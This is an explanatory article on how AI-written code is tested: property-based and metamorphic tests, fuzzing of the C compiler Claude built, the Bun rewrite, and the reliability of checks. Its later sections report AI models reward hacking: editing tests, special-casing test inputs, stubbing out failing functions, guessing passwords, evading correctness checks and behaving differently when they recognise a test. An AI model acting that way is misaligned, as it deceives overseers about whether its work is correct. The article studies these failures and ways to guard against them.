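Another report concerned a function in the package python-dateutil that calculates the date of Easter. The agent proposed that Easter must fall on a Sunday, and found years in which the function's result did not. The failures came from an option that gives the date in the Julian calendar, which is now 13 days behind the modern one. Easter 2025, for instance, fell on Sunday 20 April, which is 7 April in the Julian calendar. Python treats 7 April 2025 as a modern date, which was a Monday. The developers replied that the function worked as intended, though they agreed this was confusing.

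The agent's property is true of Easter, but not of the number the function is supposed to return. A similar report was about `LookupDict`, a class in the Requests library that did not behave like a Python dictionary. Its name and code suggest that it should, but a developer had already said in 2022 that it was never meant to. More test inputs would not have helped in either case, because only the developers knew what they had intended.

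In a second round, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug. They dropped any report that an expert was unsure about, then checked the rest themselves before sending any to developers.

### Newer models and larger programs

In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same prompt with the newer Claude Opus 5. They tested ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, and the remote-login program OpenSSH. Most of the ten take input in their own language, so the agent has to generate valid queries or programs as well as judge the results.

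One bug was in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. In cronie, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day from Sunday, so the job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model as a reference program, working from the manual page instead of the code, and compared the model's run times with those that cronie's own listing tool printed. For a period that started on a Sunday, the tool wrongly included midnight on Monday.

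The researchers sent 180 reports to developers. In 44 cases, someone else had independently reported the bug. Developers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the rest. The documentation stated the property for 78% of the agent's tests, which probably helps explain why developers rejected so few reports.

Many of the test failures were still false alarms. When Naziri and colleagues ran the finished tests for half an hour per program and examined 30 of the distinct failures, only 9 were real faults. This result can't be compared directly with the 56% from the earlier study, because that figure was based on reports the agent had already judged genuine.

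Fuzzers built for compilers were still better at causing crashes. On GCC and Clang, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found 4, with none in common. But most of the bugs the agent found across the ten programs were wrong results, which a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would miss.

Reports from real projects do not show how many bugs an agent overlooked. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this using 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. Each bug broke a documented rule, but the library's existing tests did not catch it. When the prompt asked for property-based tests of the documented behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the bugs and Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. Opus 4.8 found only 39.3% when the prompt asked just for a test that fails, because it usually stopped after the first bug.

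The two prompts also led to different mistakes. In a sample of failures under the open-ended prompt, 59% came from a wrong expected value. With property-based tests, the mistake was more often in the generator. In 31% of the sampled failures the agent had filtered out the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% it had drawn values from the wrong range. A model can therefore state the right property and still miss the bug. The benchmark covers only bugs that contradict the documentation, so it can't measure how well a model guesses unwritten intentions.

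### Generated metamorphic relations

Language models can also suggest metamorphic relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In an early experiment on nine systems, ChatGPT proposed some correct relations, even for systems that nobody had tested with metamorphic relations before, but many others were vague or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed some valid relations that human testers had overlooked and others that sounded plausible but were false.

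More guidance seems to help. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, researchers gave a model background on the method, had it check its own suggestions, and revised the prompt after feedback from experts. The model recovered all 44 relations that experts had identified and found 24 more. This shows how few relations the model missed, but a tester also needs to know how many of its suggestions were false.

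Developers must also turn a relation written in prose into code before they can test with it. They often write only one example, such as a date and the following day, both typed in by hand. A system called MR-Adopt works out the general rule from such a pair and writes a function for it, in this case one that adds a day to any date. Zheng and colleagues report that it succeeded for more than 72% of the incomplete relations it was given.

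Another system in the survey, Metamon, uses tests that only record what the code does. It prompts a model to judge whether the recorded behaviour matches the documentation, and repeats the question in logically equivalent or opposite forms to check that the answers are consistent. On 9,482 pairs of documentation and tests, 72% of the mismatches it reported were real, and it found 48% of all real mismatches. A mismatch can mean faulty code or outdated documentation, and a developer has to decide which.

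### One model for the code and another for the properties

If one model writes a program and then tests it, the tests may repeat the program's mistakes. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Maaz and colleagues, split the work between two models. One model writes the code, and the other writes property-based tests from the task description. The first model then uses any test failures to revise its program. This produced better code than feedback from tests based on individual examples.

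The second model derives the properties from the description, so a mistake in the code, such as version A's doubled length, should not carry over into them. But both models read the same description, and different models tend to make the same errors, so both may misread it in the same way.

### Tests that agents add to real projects

Coding agents write most of their tests during everyday programming, without a prompt designed for finding bugs. *All Smoke, No Alarm* examines 86,156 sets of changes to test files that five coding agents made in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 80.2% added only weak checks or none. A weak check might confirm that a result exists, or that one function called another, without looking at the value. A strong check compares the output with a particular value or expects a particular error.

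An agent may have edited a test file that already had assertions, so the 80.2% is not the share of test files that lacked them. New files are a fairer test because the agent wrote everything in them. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Strong checks appeared in 25.6% of changes made to fix a bug and 18.2% of those made to add a feature. These figures describe agents from 2025, and current ones may do better.

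Even the strong checks may be wrong. The researchers classified tests by searching for patterns in the code. This method can detect that a test compares two values, but not whether the expected value is right. A test that requires version B to return 10 km would count as strong.

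## What happened when large AI-written programs were tested this way?

Coding agents often write weak tests, so several developers who had agents build large programs relied on an existing oracle. Some used an established program that did the same task, and others used a test suite that people had built up over years. The best-documented case is Claude's C Compiler, which outsiders fuzzed within weeks of its release in February 2026.

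### GCC as the oracle for Linux

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in the programming language Rust, without internet access. Each agent picked up a new task whenever it finished one. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Most of Carlini's own effort went into the tests and feedback, because agents with a faulty verifier will solve the wrong problem.

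The agents began with existing test suites for C compilers, which contain hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. This approach stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that is one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted compiler:

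1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. Run the kernel. If it works, the bug is not in the files that the new compiler handled.
3. If it fails, recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

If a single file is at fault, each build can rule out about half of the remaining files, so about ten builds are enough to find one bad file among a thousand. Agents that started from different random selections could find and fix different bugs at the same time.

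Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for failing pairs. For example, the code for one file might leave stray bits in half of a register (a storage slot in the processor), and the code for the other might wrongly read them. The fault would disappear if GCC compiled either file.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and programs such as the database Postgres and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from GCC. On x86 processors, it still called GCC for one part of the kernel, because the code it generated for that part was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

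The kernel test reveals a miscompilation only if the kernel visibly misbehaves. A wrong instruction in code that rarely runs would probably pass.

### What fuzzing found

In the first fuzzing results, reported on the compiler's GitHub page, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group produced both generators, then connected YARPGen to the compiler, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and asked OpenAI's agent Codex to fix the bug. Codex received no guidance beyond the reduced programs and two good compilers, GCC and LLVM, for comparison.

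This is one of the reduced programs, with comments added:

```c
int printf(const char *, ...);
unsigned long long seed;     // starts at 0
unsigned a = 3357492005;     // 32 bits, never negative
int b;                       // 32 bits, can be negative
void hash(long long *seed, int v) { *seed ^= v; }  // mixes v into seed
int main() {
  b = a / (long)3;           // divides a by 3, dropping any fraction
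  hash(&seed, b);
  printf("%llu\n", seed);
}
```

Dividing 3,357,492,005 by 3 gives 1,119,164,001 and a fraction. Mixing the whole number into a seed of zero leaves that number unchanged, so the program should print 1119164001.

Regehr does not say which repair fixed this program, but one of them closely matches the failure. The compiler had a fast division method that works only for numbers in the signed 32-bit range, which ends at 2,147,483,647. It wrongly treated many unsigned numbers as being in this range, including ones as large as `a`.

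Compilers often use such methods because processors divide slowly. To divide x by 3, for instance, a program can multiply x by 1,431,655,766, divide by 2³² (which is fast in binary) and drop the fraction. This gives the right answer for every x from 0 to 2,147,483,647. For the value of `a` in this program, it gives 1,119,164,002, which is 1 too high.

Codex made 11 repairs. By its own summaries, ten of them fixed errors in the size or sign of whole numbers, such as treating an unsigned number as signed. Regehr calls these surface-level mistakes, typical of someone who wrote a compiler without reading the C standard closely, and doubts that his group ever found one like them in GCC. Codex went badly wrong once, when a poorly reduced program contained undefined behaviour, but Regehr noticed and discarded that work.

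After the 11 repairs, Regehr ran each generator overnight:

| Generator | Miscompiled before the repairs | Miscompiled after the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Csmith | 14 of 101 | 0 of about 200,000 |
| YARPGen | 5 of 101 | 0 of about 200,000 |

In a post later that month, *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) mentions 34 miscompilation bugs in the original compiler. The post does not list them or explain why the number is higher than 11. Regehr argues that the bugs would not have survived if Carlini's agents had used Csmith and YARPGen from the start.

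### What the clean runs cover

By the 3/n rule, 200,000 passes put the failure rate below about 15 in a million, with 95% confidence, for the kind of programs each generator writes. The Csmith result is more impressive because Codex had worked only from YARPGen's failures. If it had only patched those examples, Csmith would probably still have found faults. Regehr had thought the compiler might be so specialised to its original tests that it couldn't be repaired.

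Neither generator covers all of C, however, and Regehr expects the compiler to have more bugs in the parts they leave out.

The generators also produce only valid programs, so they cannot test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers, tested this by hand in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). Claude's compiler accepted many programs that the C standard requires a compiler to report as errors, such as one that does arithmetic on a whole record instead of a number. Jones suspects this happens because models learn mostly from code that compiles.

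Comparing outputs cannot reveal poor optimisation either, because a slow program prints the same answer as a fast one. Jones found that the compiler includes code for a common optimisation, avoiding calculating the same expression twice, but in a few tests this code had no effect on the instructions produced. Carlini reports that even with all optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off.

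### JustHTML

Other developers have used agents to reproduce software that already had a detailed test suite. *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* (Stenström, 2025) describes a Python program of about 3,000 lines that reads web pages. Most of the difficulty is in handling broken pages. The HTML5 standard defines the correct result even for mismatched tags such as `<b><p></b></i>`, and a public collection of thousands of tests records the expected results.

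The agent's first attempt passed fewer than 1% of the tests. It eventually passed all of them but was slow, so Stenström threw the code away and had the agent start again, this time following the logic of an existing Rust parser. The second version also reached 100%, compared with 88% for the standard's reference implementation.

Stenström then assumed that the tests covered everything important and told the agent to delete any code that no test ran. One part of the program shrank from 786 lines to 453, and the parser became faster.

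Worried that this had gone too far, Stenström had the agent write a fuzzer that generated broken pages. The fuzzer broke the parser, and the agent fixed each failure and added a test for it. The parser then handled 3 million generated pages without crashing. But a parser can build the wrong structure without crashing, so if the deleted code had handled some rare kind of broken page, the fuzzer might never have revealed the loss. Running another parser on the same pages and comparing the structures could have revealed it.

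### Converting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

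Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, rather than in Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the 60,624 tests contained nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

Sumner also had Claude review its own code. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. Each reviewer saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the changes were wrong. One reviewer noticed that the program would release memory while another library was still using it, and then release it again, although the code had compiled without errors. Compiling was also a poor oracle because when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with stubs.

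Bun lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The new version had passed the whole test suite, so none of the tests had exposed them. The developers have since fixed all 19, which include:

- *A missing action.* In Zig, the developers had put an instruction inside a check that always ran. The Rust version of the check disappears from the released program, and the instruction disappeared with it. This broke automatic page updates in some web projects.
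- *An odd number of bytes.* Some text uses two bytes per character. If a file had one byte left over, the old version ignored it and the new one crashed.
- *A placeholder.* An agent used 64 as a temporary size for blocks of memory that should have held 2,048 entries. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

The last regression also exposed an older off-by-one error in the Zig code, which the agents had copied into the Rust version. The smaller limit made this error reachable, and the Rust version then stopped instead of writing past the end of its memory.

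After the merge, the developers began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock. By July 2026, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, and a person reviews each one. The new version was already running inside Anthropic's Claude Code by then, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

Some people were less impressed by the conversion because the agents had the old program to compare against. The developer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), replies that they undersell the result, since AI can refine a complex program until it works if someone builds a system to verify it. The conversion is strong evidence of what agents can do with a good oracle, but little evidence of how they would do on a program that has none.

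### A game rebuilt byte by byte

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using AI agents to *decompile* a popular shooting game, or reconstruct its source code from the instructions in the finished product. The three-month project aimed for an accurate and complete recreation. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte.

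*Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* explains *matching decompilation*, in which the reconstructed source has to compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. This is a much stricter comparison than running both versions. A function that matches needs no test inputs, because identical instructions do the same thing on every input, provided that any other functions they call also behave the same.

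A mismatch doesn't prove that a function is wrong, because two programmers can write the same calculation differently and get different instructions. Some of the remaining 17% of functions may therefore be correct. In the terms of Staats and colleagues, matching is a sound oracle for reproducing the game but not a complete one. Matching also defines the original as correct, so the matched functions keep any bugs they had in the original. It doesn't test whether a person could understand the new source code.

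### Testing in place of review

Dan Luu argues in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that people may not need to read an agent's code if it passes strong tests. He draws on a decade at Centaur, a company that designed x86 processors. Engineers there did not review each other's code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines tested the work of roughly 20 designers around the clock, with about 80% generating and running new tests. According to Luu, Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

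When people object that unreviewed code is too risky, Luu answers that ordinary software companies review their code and still ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person. With agents, one developer can also produce more code than ten people could read.

The thousandfold figure is a rough estimate, and Centaur's record may be hard to repeat. About half of its engineers were testing specialists, and testing took roughly 55% of the company's effort. Centaur's x86 processors also had to run the same programs as Intel's, so the right answers were easier to find than for most new software. Luu replies that the approach has since worked on every kind of software people said it wouldn't suit.

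Even so, Luu does not think agents can yet run this process alone. The fuzzers they write often find serious bugs within minutes, but miss basic cases that a fuzzer hastily written by a person would cover. When agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything the tests don't constrain gets worse quickly. Luu has not found a way to close these gaps without outside information, such as occasional human advice or customers' complaints. At Luu's employer, agents turn such complaints into proposed fixes, but people still review each one.

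Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, takes a different view of what people need to read, and wants engineers at Modular, Lattner's company, to understand AI-written code as thoroughly as code they wrote themselves. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) examined the compiler's source code and called it a competent textbook implementation. But some of its design seemed aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem, and Lattner expected it to do poorly outside its test suite. The first fuzzing results supported this prediction. Regehr's later results suggest the weakness was less fundamental than Lattner feared, since 11 repairs were enough to stop the failures on both generators.

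Regehr made no attempt to understand the compiler or Codex's repairs, and does not know whether they are good in any sense beyond seeming to work. Yet Regehr is not ready to give up human judgement, and lists several qualities that no automatic test measures well:

- *Architecture.* A program may work but be badly organised, which makes it hard to change later. Stenström had to guide the agent through reorganising JustHTML by hand.
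- *Needless complexity.* An agent once gave Regehr an elaborate system for coordinating parallel tasks, for a program that only ever does one thing at a time.
- *Polish.* Agents are not good at judging how an interface looks.
- *Security.* Fuzzers find many security holes, but may miss others, such as the misuse of an encryption library.

Regehr concluded in March 2026 that agents' code was generally unsuitable where these qualities matter. The Bun conversion two months later is only a partial counterexample. Sumner says the new code is about as easy to maintain as the old, but the agents translated the old code file by file, so most of the architecture came from people.

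Many of the compiler's other faults could have become tests once somebody noticed them. Jones points to a free collection of tests for the 80 sections of the C standard that say what a compiler must reject. To detect slow compiled programs, Regehr suggests counting the instructions they execute and comparing the count with unoptimised GCC's. He guesses that Claude would have done much better with this feedback. These examples support Luu's view that better tests can do much of a reviewer's work. But a person had to examine the compiler to find that these tests were missing, and Regehr knows of no good test for architecture.

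## Do the checks still work when code is optimised to pass them?

Testers developed most of these methods to find accidental mistakes. But a coding agent often revises its program until the tests pass, and developers also train models on test results. Both processes favour programs that pass the tests, whether or not they are correct.

### What a pass means after many attempts

Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for a hard task, and 1% of them are correct. A check accepts all 100 correct programs and rejects 98% of the 9,900 wrong ones, so 198 wrong programs also pass. Only about a third of the 298 accepted programs are correct. An agent that starts from scratch after each failure and stops at the first pass has the same one-in-three chance of returning a correct program.

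The share depends on the programmer as well as the check:

| Candidates that are right | Accepted programs that are right, if 2% of wrong ones pass | The same, if 0.1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

Even if the model can't solve the task, an incorrect program will pass after an average of 50 attempts.

Retrying also makes the 3/n rule unreliable. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. If an agent submits 20 such programs, each tested on 300 new inputs, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes. To apply the rule again, the tester has to run the chosen program on inputs that were not used to choose it.

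### Training on test results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score comes from tests, training reinforces false passes along with true ones. The result is usually called *reward hacking*. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term when a model settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

Suppose training makes all 298 accepted programs more likely by the same factor, until the model writes almost nothing else. Nearly every program now passes, but two thirds are wrong. The check has not changed, but it now accepts almost all wrong programs instead of 2% of them. A miss rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate afterwards. Training could also increase the share of wrong programs, because one shortcut may work on many tasks, while each task needs its own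 right answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes flawed training tasks of this kind. Some tasks that used a computer's graphical interface began at a login screen but supplied no password, so training rewarded guessing one. On separate test tasks with the same obstacle, this model and every other Claude model in the comparison tried to guess the password every time, so the test does not show how much this training run contributed to this behaviour. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and removed those from future runs.

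### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to measure how often models cheat, because a false pass looks like a true one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this by making the tests contradict the task. For the route program, this might mean changing the expected length from 7 km to 8 km, or keeping the test for 7 km and adding another that requires 8 km on the same map. A program that follows the specification then fails, so any pass counts as cheating.

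ImpossibleBench used a model to alter the tests of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 competition problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, it discarded any altered tests that the original developers' patch still passed. The agents could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions. They were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but on only 2.9% of the competition problems altered in the same way. The table gives rates on SWE-bench tasks whose tests contradicted each other. In the last column, the agent could end the task by sending a message that asked for human help:

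| Model | Cheating rate | With a way to ask for help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Much smaller drop |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including *special-casing*, in which the program recognises a test and returns the expected output. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

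Instructions affected cheating much more on the competition problems than on SWE-bench. On competition problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, loosening the instructions raised its cheating rate from 54% to 66%. Letting models submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the versions with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

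These tests cannot be passed honestly, so the rates do not show how often a model cheats when it could solve the task properly. The rates are also from 2025. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives results for a different set of impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of the time, or 37.5% when the prompt discouraged hacking. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rates were 37.5% and 20%.

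### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Anthropic also had a model review training episodes for attempts to obtain answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On coding tasks shared by several recent models, it flagged attempts in roughly 20–28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Successful cheating was much rarer. On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. The low success rate therefore seems to be due more to the environments withholding the reward than to a lack of attempts. Both sets of figures exclude cheating that the reviewing model missed.

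*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a similar review. The team's Qwen-Turbo model fitted its code too closely to visible tests in 30% of attempts, altered the evaluation code in about 8% and altered the tests in about 4%. Attempts using these three shortcuts passed less often than the overall average of 60%, while attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time. The model may have used the three shortcuts on the tasks it found hardest, so the lower pass rates do not show that they were useless.

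How often agents hack also depends on the opportunity a task gives them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) studied agents doing AI research and found hacking in most runs on one task but in none on a set of mathematics problems. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 hacks per run and Kimi K3 0.8, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for two GPT models. An agent that remembers earlier attempts may also repeat a successful hack. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten rounds of the word game Wordle with a hidden solution they could access. Two of the five models never used it, but the other three almost always used it again after the first time.

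Newer models may behave differently in a test because they recognise it as one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. In one environment designed to tempt the model to cheat, adding a line that identified the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

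In 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity also linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, so a low cheating rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

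### Sakana's GPU kernels

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote GPU kernels and an evolutionary search kept improving the best ones. Sakana claimed it could make code 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, but outsiders could not reproduce the speeds. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels with exposing the problem. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that Sakana admitted the flaw within days.

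Searching for the fastest kernel makes false passes especially harmful. A kernel that skips work can be faster than any that does all of it, so even a few that get past the correctness check will rise to the top of the ranking. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), includes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark.

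Other researchers had the same problem. *Kevin* (2025), which covers a model trained on KernelBench tasks, reports that reward hacking was prevalent and that the researchers added strict rules to prevent it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common hacks and makes the benchmark's tests more robust.

A year later, researchers still had to clean Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels before using it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If a review found that the kernel gamed the test or contained only PyTorch code, the researchers rejected it and tried the next fastest.

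### Fresh inputs and protected tests

Special-casing works only if the program can recognise the test inputs. A tester can prevent this by drawing random inputs after the agent has finished, then comparing the outputs with a reference program or checking a property. If this cuts the share of wrong programs that pass from 2% to 0.1%, the share of accepted programs that are right rises from 34% to 91% in the example above. Fresh inputs do not help against a fault that is very rarely triggered or that the oracle cannot detect. For example, version A of the route program, which doubles every length, passes the tripling check on any map.

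Hiding the tests reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but also reduced success on the original tasks. An agent that cannot see an altered test cannot know which wrong answer would pass it, so the drop in cheating is weaker evidence for hiding tests than it seems. The repairs to Claude's C Compiler are a better example of a held-out check, because Codex worked only from the failures YARPGen found, and the compiler then passed Csmith's tests too. But a held-out check loses its independence if developers repeatedly use its results to choose between programs or models.

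The agent should also not be able to change the tests, the reference program or the code that compares outputs. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only preserved more of the agents' legitimate performance than hiding them. Read-only tests worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but did not stop special-casing.

*The Verification Horizon* also reports a large reduction in hacking. The Qwen team used an AI judge to remove training tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match their tests, and monitored how the model reached its solutions. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so judged by that alone, the model would have seemed to get worse. These figures reflect the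 combined effect of the filtering and monitoring, and they depend on recognising the hacks.

Cheating can be difficult to detect. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to spot it in transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of cases on the competition problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the agent gave a plausible reason for following the altered test, and the researchers could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

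### Opposed checks

Regehr recommends pairing checks so that an easy way to satisfy one violates the other. His example is a part of a compiler that works out, before the program runs, which bits of a number will always be 0 or always be 1. For each operation, such as addition, the compiler needs a *transfer function*, which takes what is known about the inputs and returns what is known about the result.

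Suppose x is 000 or 010 in binary (0 or 2), and y is 001 (1). Their sum is 001 or 011 (1 or 3). The first bit is therefore always 0 and the last always 1, while the middle bit may be either. Writing "?" for an unknown bit, the best answer is 0?1:

| Answer | Sound? | Known bits |
|---|---|---|
| ??? | Yes | 0 |
| 0?1 | Yes | 2 |
| 001 | No, because x may be 2 | 3 |

Here a transfer function is *sound* if every bit it reports as known is certain, and more *precise* if it leaves fewer bits unknown. A model scored only on soundness could write a function that always returns "???", which leaves every bit unknown, while a model scored only on precision could write one that reports every bit as known. To score well on both, the function has to identify the bits that are certain. For short numbers, a tool can check this by trying every possible value, so nobody needs to know the best answer beforehand.

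Regehr gave tools that measured both qualities to Codex, which then produced better transfer functions than any he had seen in a real compiler or from his own group's random search. Some were very long because neither tool limited their size, but Regehr considers that easy to fix. He did not report how often wrong functions passed, so the result is evidence that the two tools guided Codex well, but it does not measure whether they reduced false passes.

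The full check on the route program also combines two opposed checks. Checking the route itself rules out lengths that are too low, and the certificate rules out lengths that are too high. Such a pair works only if both checks withstand the search. Sakana also had two opposed goals, speed and correctness, but the search got round the correctness check.

### Can a weaker evaluator judge a stronger programmer?

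If these checks hold up, people could use code from a model that programs better than they do. The argument has three premises:

1. Checking a program is easier than writing it.
2. The check is independent of the program's author.
3. The check covers the qualities that matter.

The first premise is true of some tasks, such as multiplying matrices or finding a shortest route. *The Verification Horizon* argues that the reverse is now true for coding agents, because a strong model can easily produce complex code while people's intentions are hard to specify. In some of its training tasks, the instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions. The premise therefore holds best when someone can state exactly what counts as a right answer.

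Older, less capable models vetted Anthropic's computer-use environments and missed hacks that Mythos 5.1 later found. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these hacks when given much more computing time and better instructions, but it does not say how much this narrows the gap with Mythos 5.1.

A program and its tests can share a mistake even when different models wrote them, so the tests are not always an independent check. Training a model on a check also makes the model depend on that check, even if someone else wrote it. The Qwen team concludes that developers must keep improving their checks as models improve. But developers do not need to keep improving a check if its guarantee has been proved for every possible answer and the model cannot tamper with it.

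The third premise is the hardest to meet, because Regehr knows of no good automatic test for architecture and some other qualities. The Qwen team tried to cover more of what users want. For web pages, an AI judge operated the finished page in a browser, which made it less likely to reward needless length than judges that only read the code. For longer projects, another AI agent inspected the code and tested it against the specification. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that checks rely more on open-ended judgement as they get closer to what the user really intends, and that a model, as it grows stronger, can learn to exploit an AI judge.
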